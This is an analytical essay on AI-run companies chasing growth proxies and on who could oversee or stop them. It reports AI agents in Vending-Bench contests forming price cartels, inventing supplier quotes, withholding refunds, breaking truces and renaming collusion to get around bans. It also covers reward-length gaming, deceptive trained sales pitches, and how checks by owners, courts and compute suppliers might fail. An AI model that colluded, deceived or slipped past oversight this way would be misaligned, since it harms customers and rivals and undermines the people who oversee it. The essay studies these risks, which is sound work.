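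*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful when someone pursues it hard. Whether a company's proxy does depends on how the largest gains from accounting tricks compare with the largest honest gains. The gains from tricks can be very large, because a company can record a sale on paper without building a factory.

Following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways a proxy can fail. In the simplest, the proxy is only a rough guide to the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In another, the proxy tracks the goal only over the usual range. A battery company that doubles its sales probably serves more drivers, but one that grows a thousandfold will run out of drivers to serve.

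The proxy and the goal may also rise together only because a third factor raises both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that scores a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the program may learn to reward length, which leads the model to write longer answers that are no better.

Finally, someone can manipulate the measure itself. The models in those 2022 experiments weren't capable enough to try. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander had already predicted that automated companies would hack the stock market to raise their own share prices. A software manager that keeps the company's books might not need to hack anything, because it could enter false figures directly.

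### What happens to the things a target leaves out

A proxy can also fail without being gamed, because it leaves out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission does lasting damage. In their model, people care about several things that draw on the same limited resources, and the software's target includes only some of those things. The software raises its score on that target step by step, by any physically possible route, and never stops.

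Their example is a website that recommends posts and videos. People care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents limited attention and screen space. The designers put only the first two in the target because they are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each.

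| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the target | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

For a while, the target score and the total rise together, and anyone looking only at results would conclude that the designers had chosen well. Then the total falls, slowly at first. Raising the score by the final 1% leaves people almost two points worse off.

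In this version, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited. The main theorem covers worlds where things can keep getting worse. Let s be a state of the world, U(s) its total value to people, and C(s) ≤ 0 the condition that there are enough resources for it. The theorem requires that, for every level of value u, the states satisfying

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. This is typical when people get less and less from each extra unit of something, or have to give up more and more for it. Now choose any level of value, however low. If at least one of the omitted things can get bad enough, software pursuing the incomplete target will eventually push the total below that level. It makes no difference which things the target includes or how the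 software searches.

A growth objective fits these conditions fairly well. Factories use land, ore and electricity that people also want, and a family gets less from its tenth battery than from its first. But the theorem doesn't include a timescale, and a company may be able to grow without taking anything from anyone while resources lie idle. The mathematics also allows losses "without limit", whereas real losses have a limit because a river can't get worse than dead, although losses at that limit might still be bad enough to matter.

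### How people could prevent the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the software leave everything outside its target unchanged, so that a higher score can only be an improvement. They admit this is hard, because it means protecting a large number of things without a list of them. It seems especially hard for a company told to expand, since almost any new plant changes the land around it.

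The second remedy is for a person to check the results regularly and change the target. At each check, they should include whatever would benefit people most for the resources it uses. In the first row of the table, a little more revenue is worth seven times as much by this standard as a little more diversity, so revenue belongs in the target. In the second row the two are equal, and in the third, a little more diversity is worth seven times as much as a little more revenue. Similarly, growth may be the right target for a company in a country with few batteries, but the wrong one thirty years later.

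This remedy, too, works only if the software doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their changes to its target. If it might waste resources, the only policy that guarantees people won't end up worse off is to switch it off immediately. If people could combine both remedies, the outcome in the model would be the best possible. A permanent growth objective rules out the second remedy.

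*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes another remedy, limiting what the software can do. The paper studies fixed objectives that score only outcomes, and gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing one will produce a catastrophe. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In the paper's example of software that runs an electricity grid, a system acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it would be very unlikely to cause a blackout. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount can even produce valuable results, as stopping after about 30 plans does for the battery company.

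They also argue that a safe objective for an extremely capable system would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. "Make capacity rise as fast as possible" contains very little. But the proof assumes a system that fully maximises one fixed score, and it isn't clear that today's language models do this.

### Why the list is always incomplete

A longer target that also covers rivers, prices and safety could still leave out something that matters. Lawyers and economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

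People leave gaps in contracts because they can't imagine everything that might happen, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some things at reasonable cost. They leave other gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face close equivalents of these problems, which makes faulty objectives "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

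Adding easily measured goals to the target can make things worse. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Paying mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. A software manager rewarded only for capacity would have a similar reason to neglect battery safety, unless fires reduced its capacity.

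Economists would solve some of these cases by selling the firm to the agent. A mechanic who owns the garage also loses money when it gets a bad reputation. For an AI system, the equivalent would be an objective that includes everything its owners value, but nobody can write a complete list of those things.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people fill in the gaps. Suppose you pay someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase appears in her way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage or lose the job, and she would probably feel ashamed. If the two of you disagreed, a court could decide what the contract implied. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution will require AI systems that can consult the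 same outside sources of norms and law that people use.

They wrote this in 2018, when a robot could plausibly have had no information about the value of vases. Today's language models can describe contract law, good manners and the price of antique vases, so it is important to find out how they use that knowledge when they have a target to meet. Researchers can test this.

### Raising the number without serving anyone

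A battery company's production capacity doesn't measure what its batteries cost, whether they catch fire, who breathes the fumes, who receives the profits or whether anybody needs more batteries. Revenue includes the price, but a higher price counts as an improvement. Either figure can rise while people gain nothing or lose something, as four simple examples show.

- **Acquisitions.** A company with revenue of $100 million buys a rival with $80 million, which adds 80% without producing another battery.
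- **Debt.** A company with $125 million of assets borrows $100 million at 8% and buys bonds that pay 5%. Its assets have also risen by 80%, and it loses $3 million a year.
- **Sales between affiliates.** Two related companies sell each other the same $1 million batch of batteries, with one sale every working day. After 250 days they have recorded $250 million of revenue between them, and no customer has received a battery.
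- **Harm to outsiders.** A company saves $1 million by dumping waste in a river, which takes $3 million off the value of houses downstream, and spends the money on new machines.

When one parent owns both companies, accountants deal with the problem in the third example by cancelling out sales within the group before they report its revenue. This is harder if a company replicates and its offspring no longer share an owner, because their auditors may treat their sales to each other as ordinary trade between separate businesses.

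If the target were physical capacity, the circular sales would be pointless, but the company could still buy its rival's plants, borrow to build plants that never run, and pollute the river. The owner could close each of these gaps with a better definition of growth, but someone would have to notice it first, and under the proposal nobody is assigned to look for gaps.

### AI agents in competition

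Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, puts several AI models at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money. Andon Labs tells each model to do whatever it takes to finish the year with the most money, an objective that consists almost entirely of a proxy.

In an early contest against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. According to 1 Smart Business Story, a business newsletter, it also told a supplier that other distributors were offering crisps at 50 to 80 cents a packet, and Andon Labs found that it had invented those quotes.

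Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five contests between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and Opus 4.8 accepted such offers but GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor so dependent on it for wholesale supplies that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". This is a more worrying form of the vase problem because the model could describe the implied term against price-fixing and still looked for a way around it.

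Five contests is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran more in other simulated businesses. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference may be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechFeed's Japanese summary gives the final balances, and TechRepublic reports how many truces each model broke across all runs.

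| Model | Final balance | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | 1 |

TechFeed also makes clear that Opus 5's record of $11,182 came from the single-machine version, although Vending Times had attributed it to this contest.

Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and ways to divide up products. Five days before these results appeared in the press, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The results and Anthropic's claim could both be true, because a model may behave well in most tests and badly in one that rewards it only for making money.

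GPT-5.6 Sol broke fewer truces, but Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how it persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost every seller $1.50. When they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

### How much these contests prove

The instructions are unusually harsh. Few owners tell a manager to do whatever it takes, and a sentence about honesty might have changed the models' behaviour a good deal. The models also had reason to think that nobody could get hurt. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that believes this may treat a refund as a move in a game, and might behave better with real customers.

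By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000. It watched them for deception and scams, but a few office machines are too small a business to show how agents would treat competitors across a whole industry.

It isn't clear that misconduct increased earnings. Fable 5 finished last in its contests. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 while refunding every customer and quoting suppliers real prices, though it also joined price cartels. The contests are therefore better evidence that agents will try these methods than that the methods work.

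Perhaps the most encouraging result is that some models behaved much better than others under the same instructions. Fable 5 itself refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. So training can give a model scruples that aren't part of the goal it is given. Andon Labs wonders whether these scruples depend on how easy an act is to detect, since quiet collusion is harder to spot than fraud, but that is speculation from very few runs.

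### Training for sales, and prices without a conspiracy

Vending-Bench gives a target to already-trained models, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained small language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14%. Some of the deception appeared even when the models had instructions to be truthful, which suggests that such instructions wouldn't fully solve the problem. But the simulated customers judged only the text of a pitch and could not receive a bad product and refuse to buy again, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons that honest selling is profitable.

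Prices can also rise when agents don't send one another any messages. Suppose Sol and its two rivals sell 90 drinks a day between them. At $2.15, each sells 30 and makes $19.50 in profit. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and takes every customer, it makes $57.60 that day. But if the others respond with a price war that drives everyone down to $1.51, each then makes 30 cents a day. After three days, the seller that cut its price has made $58.20, less than the $58.50 it would have made if all three had stayed at $2.15. A program that learns from experience could discover that undercutting its rivals is less profitable, even if it has no concept of a cartel.

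Hadfield and Koh call it remarkable that independent AI agents have kept prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games. In one experiment they cite, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing companies over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above that level.

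Given that sensitivity to wording, an owner could prevent some of the harm with a better sentence or cause it with a careless one. The market in the experiment was very simple, with no new companies entering to offer lower prices. The 2026 contests don't replicate the experiment, because their models could email each other. For evidence from outside the laboratory, Hadfield and Koh point to German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017.

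The cause may be partly a flaw in how these programs learn. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that simpler pricing algorithms collude because they don't try lower prices enough, and that forcing them to experiment brings prices closer to the competitive level. If so, more capable software might compete harder, but it might also predict the price war in the example and avoid it.

### Which mistakes losses correct

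Someone who still favours a growth objective could reply that losses eventually correct bad proxies, as Branwen argues. That is true of some of the tricks. A company that borrows at 8% to earn 5% gets poorer every year, and circular sales have transport and tax costs, so both tricks should end in bankruptcy.

But dumping waste, withholding refunds and fixing prices can all be profitable. Losses correct a company only when the harm it does drives away customers or makes lenders refuse to fund more. People downstream of the battery plant may never have bought a battery. An automated company that sells only to other companies would also have fewer human customers who could leave.

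Buying a rival may be the hardest case to judge, because profit goes up whether the new owner runs the plants better or only gains the power to raise prices.

### A goal plus prohibitions

Owners could instead limit the objective with rules, such as "grow, but don't pollute, mislead customers or fix prices". In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander argues that this may not be enough, because giving a superintelligent system a goal and rules that block it amounts to challenging it to find a loophole. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent system will always find one.

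If the battery company's owners ban acquisitions, the software manager could lease all of a rival's plants for 99 years. If they ban long leases too, it could lend the rival money in exchange for control of the rival's production. Fable 5's plan to make a competitor dependent on its supplies was similar, and its phrase "market stabilization" shows how a model might try to avoid a ban by renaming what it does.

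In Alexander's more dramatic examples, an automated company might obey a Brazilian ban on paving over the Amazon only until it found a workaround. It might even destroy South America if it thought this would raise its share price, since it could pursue shareholder value without keeping the shareholders alive.

I would put less weight on "always" than on the direction of the argument.

"Always" is a claim about systems that don't exist yet, and Alexander accepts that regulation "sort of helps" with today's companies. A ban on dumping also makes dumping more expensive, even if a few companies evade it. Prohibitions seem most useful when a breach is easy to see and hard to pass off as something else, as with a limit on lead in a river. They are much weaker against things like unfair prices, which people recognise more easily than they can define.

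A limit on the goal may work better than a list of prohibitions. Suppose the manager with 1,000 plans takes the first one it finds that earns at least $5 million, instead of looking for the highest revenue. It would adopt the circular scheme only about once in 560 attempts, and the average benefit to people would be about $7.5 million. That is less than the $9.1 million from choosing the best of ten plans, but far better than the result of a complete search. However, someone has to set the $5 million threshold and adjust it as conditions change, and the company has to give up the instruction to grow as fast as possible.

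### What human discretion adds

Companies run by people do many of the same things. Alexander lists environmental destruction, slave labour, biased research and the capture of regulators. Human managers also fix prices, often knowing it is illegal. A fair comparison would therefore be between automated companies and real human boards, not ideal ones.

People rarely pursue a single number as hard as they could. A manager tends to stop searching once she has found a decent plan. She may also live near a river the plan would pollute, dislike lying to suppliers or worry about prison, and a colleague who disagrees with her can call a journalist. These motives are unreliable, but they are independent of the target, so they sometimes stop a plan that would help meet it. Trained scruples could provide some of the same restraint in software, as GPT-5.5's refusals suggest, though copies of one model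 would all share the same gaps.

People can also notice that the target leaves out something nobody had thought of before. A rule-following software manager can protect a river that is on its list. If the river isn't listed, a person who smells the water can add it, or decide that the company is already big enough. She needs only to care about something the target omits and have the power to change the instruction; she doesn't have to be wiser than the software in general.

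Whoever checks the company also has to act in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only if the software changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it. If automated industry could double in about a year, as Binder estimates, a board that met annually would find that the company had doubled in size since the last meeting.

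## Who could still correct or stop such a company

Even if a board can't keep up with the software that manages its company, other people still have power over the company. Owners can vote, lenders can refuse to lend, insurers can cancel a policy, and suppliers can stop supplying its computers. Courts and regulators can give the company orders. Most of these people don't need to understand the software, because they control something it needs in order to grow.

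Outsiders such as lenders and data centre owners have power over the company only as long as it needs them. A company with a growth objective has ordinary business reasons to pay off its lenders and build its own data centres, and each step leaves one fewer outsider who can stop it. The company could therefore become very hard to correct even if it never tries to escape anyone's control.

### Owners, lenders and insurers

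Owners have the broadest power because they can change the company's objective. If enough shareholders agree, they can elect a board that pays dividends, or wind the company up. But they know mainly what they read in the accounts, which the software may prepare. They also have little reason to complain about a company that grows by 20% a year until they want their money. The threat of a takeover helps only if somebody can buy enough voting shares. If companies own one another in a ring, as in Pueyo's scenario, the software that manages one company might cast the shareholder votes that approve another's plans.

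A lender watches whether the company can repay. It can demand audited accounts, forbid the sale of important plants, and go to court after a missed payment. But it has little reason to step in when a company poisons a river and still pays on time. A company that funds its growth from its own earnings doesn't need a lender.

Insurers have more reason to care about harm to outsiders, because they pay for it. Suppose a battery plant has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would do $200 million of damage to its neighbours, for an average cost of $2 million a year. If the plant's owner is a company with only $5 million, it can't lose more than that, so the fire risk costs it an average of only $50,000 a year. An insurer covering the full $200 million would charge at least $2 million a year, and would probably charge less if the company installed better sprinklers. The software manager would then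 have a reason to buy them, even if its objective didn't include protecting the neighbours.

However, the company would be unlikely to pay $2 million to cover a $50,000 risk unless the law required it. Insurers also base their prices on past accidents, and a new kind of plant run by new software has no accident record. If a hundred plants run copies of the same software, one mistake could burn down many of them in the same week, and the insurer might be unable to pay.

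### Suppliers of computing power

An AI system can't do anything without computing power. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as a hard limit on any software, whatever its goal. This dependence also gives the owner of a data centre unusual power over a software manager, because switching off a server takes minutes, while a lawsuit can take years.

A computing supplier knows who pays the bill and how much processing the customer uses, but not necessarily what the processing is for. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* notes that the owner of a private server can cut the power or remove the drives even if the software is encrypted. Finding harmful software on a large cloud service is harder, because it could imitate ordinary users or run only when it is unlikely to attract attention.

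A supplier may also prefer not to investigate. If the battery company spends $100 million a year on computing, a supplier that cut it off would lose that revenue, and a competitor might take the business the same day. Once the company runs its own data centres, it would fall to electricity suppliers and chip makers to cut it off, and they know even less about what it is doing.

### Courts and regulators

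Courts can order a company to pay damages, stop an activity or hand over its records. But somebody has to bring the case, and victims may not know who harmed them.

Arbel and colleagues imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because at least one of these AI agents has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and most of the others report that they followed instructions. A court could punish the user, who barely knew what was happening, but it would struggle to find out which software was responsible.

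Even when a court knows whom to blame, a company may treat damages as a business expense. For example, suppose a company saves $1 million by dumping waste that does $3 million of harm, and victims win one such case in four. The company expects to pay $750,000, so dumping is still profitable. To make it unprofitable, the court would have to award victims more than $4 million in each case they win.

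Regulators can act before anyone sues. They can inspect plants, withhold licences and demand records that no customer could get. Davis describes a study in which 40 volunteers, connected by video, ordered the same items from the same shops through the delivery platform Instacart and received different prices. Instacart said it was running brief, random tests. A single shopper would probably never have noticed the differences, but a regulator with access to the company's pricing records could check millions of orders.

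A regulator's authority also ends at its borders, and companies can choose where to register. Davis reports that Delaware gets about a quarter of its state budget from fees related to incorporation, which gives it a strong reason to write rules that companies like.

### Can a company exist without people?

The law treats a company as a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Software might therefore gain many of the powers of a person by controlling a company, even if no country recognises the software itself as a person.

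An ordinary American corporation is difficult to run without people, because its directors have to be human. A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible because its owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described how someone could use this freedom to create a company with nobody in it, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* sets out the steps. A person forms an LLC with herself as the only member, writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and then leaves. The company keeps its property and contracts but has no members.

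| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Delaware corporation law | At least one director, and every director must be human |
| Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws | Human directors, although shareholders who all agree can run the company without a board |
| Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template | The company dissolves after 90 days in a row without a member, unless the operating agreement can change this |
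| New York LLC law | A limit of 180 days after the last member leaves, or another period set in the operating agreement |

The argument that a company could permanently have no members depends on the word "unless" in the third row. The uniform act lists grounds for dissolution, such as fraud and oppression, that an operating agreement can't remove. Having no members isn't one of them, which suggests that the person who writes the agreement could remove the 90-day limit.

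But a judge could reasonably reply that lawmakers who gave a company with no members 90 days to find one didn't intend it to continue without members indefinitely. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* says companies without human managers are probably prohibited. The legal argument for a zero-member company is serious, but it is still too uncertain for a business to rely on.

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, was more alarmed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). In passages that Davis quotes, LoPucki argues that software in control of a company could use the company's rights to privacy, free speech and political spending. LoPucki also thinks governments would find this "virtually impossible" to regulate, because states compete for registrations and companies can easily move between them. That seems too strong for a company with factories or mines. It can change its registration in an afternoon,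 but the government of the place where it mines lithium can still refuse a permit or seize the mine. The warning applies better to an online business with no assets that anyone can find.

Recent American rules affect such companies but don't settle whether software may run one. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a system escapes the control of its developer or user. The law covers the firms that build AI, so it sets no requirements for who owns or directs a company that uses it.

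The US Treasury has exempted companies created in the United States from reporting their real owners to the government, as Arbel and colleagues note. That makes it harder to find out whether a person is behind an LLC. Wyoming and Tennessee have gone further towards accepting software as a manager by legally recognising decentralised autonomous organisations, which make decisions through rules in shared software.

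### A corporate form for AI

Arbel and colleagues propose that company law recognise AI managers, provided that people can always find a company's owner. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have human owners and AI managers. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public registry would list its owners.

When somebody sets up an A-corp, the managing AI would receive a secret digital key, and the company could act only with a signature made from that key. The manager could also give other agents narrower permissions. Suppose the battery company allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000, and the agent orders $40,000 of steel. The steel supplier's software checks the order against the limit in the registry and rejects it. The supplier can accept an $8,000 order, and the battery company can't later claim that the agent lacked authority.

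The registry would give victims someone to sue. Owners can normally lose only what they put into a company, but courts already make exceptions when the company has too little money for its risks or is used to hide fraud. Those exceptions would matter for a company that replicates, because it could put every dangerous plant into a separate company with almost no assets.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the software directly, since owners can't watch everything it does. They use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why this is difficult. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna may confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI system could be like the twins in either case, and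 nobody can tell which from the number of copies.

The proposal avoids this problem by making every AI in an A-corp depend on the same pool of money. A fine leaves an AI manager with less money and computing power, whatever its goal. The manager therefore has a reason to share its key only with systems that have the same goal, and to monitor the rest. If it shares the key with a system that has a different goal, that system may spend the company's money on something else. Companies where this happens would run out of money, so the survivors would tend to act as if they had one consistent goal, and fines would influence them.

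A company with a growth objective would suit this scheme very well. A $10 million fine would leave it $10 million less to spend on plants, so its software would have a clear reason to avoid fines. But the scheme favours companies with consistent goals, whether or not those goals are good for anyone. It could also make a growth objective harder to remove, because a manager pursuing growth would share control only with other systems that pursue it. The human owners could still take the company's assets as dividends and close it.

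An AI manager might also behave well until its company was rich enough to ignore the law. Arbel and colleagues reply that such software would seek resources anyway, and that courts can find and confiscate what a registered company owns. Other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop a rogue one. That is plausible while many companies are of similar size, but it would be less reassuring if most of them ran the same software, or if the rogue company supplied half the country's electricity.

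Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian can't check the registration of the vehicle that hits her and a money launderer wouldn't want to. The researchers think the law should eventually require AI agents to register when they act in public, and require businesses to verify the registration. A business that failed to check an agent might be penalised, for example by sharing liability for the harm the agent caused. Web browsers already use similar technology to verify websites, but the system would need many countries to cooperate.

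### When owners stop watching

An A-corp's owner can correct it only if she pays attention. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* examines what happens when owners delegate this monitoring too. Directors have a legal duty to monitor their company, but the duty could shrink as software improves. Nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. Similarly, if tax software became better than human specialists, a company's directors might meet their duty by making sure somebody had installed the latest update.

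This makes sense for arithmetic, which has right answers, but it works less well for a growth objective. A director could confirm that the software was the best available at increasing capacity without ever asking whether the company should still be increasing it.

Owners could eventually lose track of a business. The paper's automated newsletter might go on collecting subscriptions and paying for its server after the record of its owner had disappeared. Such a business could also have an unfair advantage, because a tax office can't easily tax a business whose owner it can't find. Some owners might therefore hide their connection.

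*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* applies old principles of property law, including accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. In the paper's main example, a company called Parent builds an AI to look for gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without telling anyone, the AI founds another company, Orphan, which sells medical software based on the AI's discoveries. If the law ever allowed software to found a company, Orphan should belong to Parent. Otherwise, Parent would have less reason to invest in such AI, and someone has to be responsible for what Orphan does.

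If nobody can trace the software to its maker, the paper would usually apply first possession, the rule that lets a hunter keep a captured wild animal. Whoever breaks the encryption and takes control would own the software and be liable for the taxes. When capture would cost more than the software is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty. It could also pay a bounty to whoever seizes or destroys software that commits crimes.

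These rules would give an abandoned company an owner, but she might not want to change it, because she would have every reason to keep a profitable business running. She would probably take some of the profit, though, which would slow the company's growth. An owner is also much easier to find for a battery company than for a newsletter, because a factory can't be hidden on a cloud server as a newsletter can.

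### Checking becomes the scarce resource

Each of these people has to find out what the company is doing before they can correct it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this need for checking will become the main limit on an automated economy. Computing makes it cheaper every year to automate a task, but checking the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. They point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

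Suppose the battery company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, and ten people can each check 50 of them. The company doubles in size every year, and so does the number of decisions.

| Years from the start | Decisions a day | Share that ten people can check | People needed to keep checking 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5% | 10 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 2.5% | 20 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 0.16% | 320 |
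| 10 | 10.2 million | 0.005% | 10,240 |

The table overstates the problem for common mistakes. If 1% of decisions are faulty, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty decision, however large the company gets, so ten people could go on spotting widespread problems for years. But if the software makes a single disastrous decision one day, their chance of finding it is only the share shown in the third column.

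A company may also have a financial reason not to check. Suppose checking a decision costs $20, and one decision in a thousand does $50,000 of damage. Each check then prevents $50 of damage on average, which is more than it costs. But if four fifths of the damage falls on people who never sue, each check saves the company only $10, so the company makes more money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues call the cost that such companies leave to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. They fear a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises quickly while people get less and less of what they wanted.

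They also expect a shortage of people who can do the checking. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates it stops training its future experts. Meanwhile, current experts write down what they know, and their employers use it to train the software that replaces them. Having one AI system check another is an unreliable substitute, because systems with similar blind spots will miss the same errors, as Anthropic's shopkeeper and its AI boss sometimes did.

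Catalini and colleagues want people in companies to set the aims and check the results, with machines doing the work in between. They also expect a growing business in guarantees, where a firm promises to pay if an AI system gets something wrong. Governments would support this by making companies liable for rare but very large losses.

This is a theory, and it may underestimate how much tools can help people check. One technician with the right equipment can test thousands of batteries a day. The theory is more convincing for results that take years to appear or that nobody knows how to measure. For example, no equipment can test whether a town needs another battery plant.

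### When human review costs sales

Competition may remove checks that everyone would prefer to keep. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how this could happen in a "production web". As companies automate one department after another, those that still wait for people to review decisions lose sales to those that don't. The automated companies eventually form a closed production loop.

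Suppose two battery makers bid for the same orders. One replies within a minute, while the other takes a day because a person has to approve each price. If the customer's software rejects bids that take longer than an hour, the second company loses every order. Its managers may think human review is wise, but they can't pay for it without sales. A bank that insists on human review could lose borrowers in the same way, and a state could lose company registrations. Nobody has to want this result, and no single person or AI system causes it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that when responsibility is spread across many participants, the usual ways of holding someone accountable stop working.

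It isn't obvious why speed should turn companies against their owners, since a company that serves its shareholders well could be just as automated as one that doesn't. Having people approve every price would slow a company down and lose it sales, but meeting once a year to reconsider its objective would lose it almost none. Competition is therefore likely to remove human approval of individual decisions long before it removes people's power to change the company's goal. Owners could keep that power for a long time at little cost, although they would need reliable information to use it well.

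*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises the broader worry that many small steps in AI development could add up to an existential risk. Arbel and colleagues consider whether A-corps would speed this up by letting AI systems accumulate wealth. They reply that AI will take over a large part of the economy anyway, and that without A-corps the gains may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical industries, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good safety record.

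All of that is possible, but it relies on voters keeping their influence while they lose their importance as workers and customers. A government that got most of its revenue from automated companies might hesitate to restrict them, especially if they could build their next plants abroad. Such laws would be much easier to pass before people depended on the companies.

### A future in which the checks mostly work

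*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, describes how things might go better. The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. By 2041, AI systems run many companies, including most new ones, and only two small countries allow a company to have no human directors. The catastrophes some people feared haven't happened. On average, automated firms have done much less harm of the kind people can sue over than the firms they replaced.

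Much of the control over these companies comes from ordinary law. The biggest companies have the most data on good management, so they start to dominate, and regulators break them up. Regulators are bolder than they were with human-run firms because splitting an automated company usually wastes less. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of management software liable if it helps a company break the law. The main suppliers then refuse to let customers use their software to do so. Targeting suppliers is clever because a few of them serve thousands of companies.

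The same rule creates a grey market. Small suppliers sell software that is more likely to break the law, and go bankrupt when the authorities catch their customers. The owners still make a profit on average. For example, someone who invests $1 million in such a supplier and takes out $500,000 a year, with a 20% chance of collapse at the end of each year, can expect to collect $2.5 million before it fails. Compulsory insurance would make this harder, since an insurer would have to cover the damage the supplier left behind.

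In the story, most regulators adopt new technology much more slowly than the companies they regulate, although Estonia experiments with automated regulators. Many human directors and officers let AI do most of their work. People also suspect that the companies are damaging society in ways nobody can agree on or measure, and lawsuits don't do much about such harm. The story is explicitly not a prediction, so it can't show that these checks would work, but it does illustrate in some detail how automated companies could be common, sometimes badly behaved and still tolerable.

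Davis would also rely on ordinary kinds of law. Governments could give more workers the rights of employees and use antitrust and consumer law to limit the practice of charging each customer a different price. They could also require companies to disclose their owners and directors, and refuse to let anything non-human own a company.

Labour law would do little about a company with no workers, or consumer law about one that sells only to other companies. Davis's proposal on ownership would matter most for a company with a growth objective, because it would keep a person in a position to change the goal. It would work better if the law also stopped that person from giving the power away, and if they had an independent source of information about the company. None of this requires new technology, but governments would have to agree on it, because companies could otherwise register somewhere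 else.
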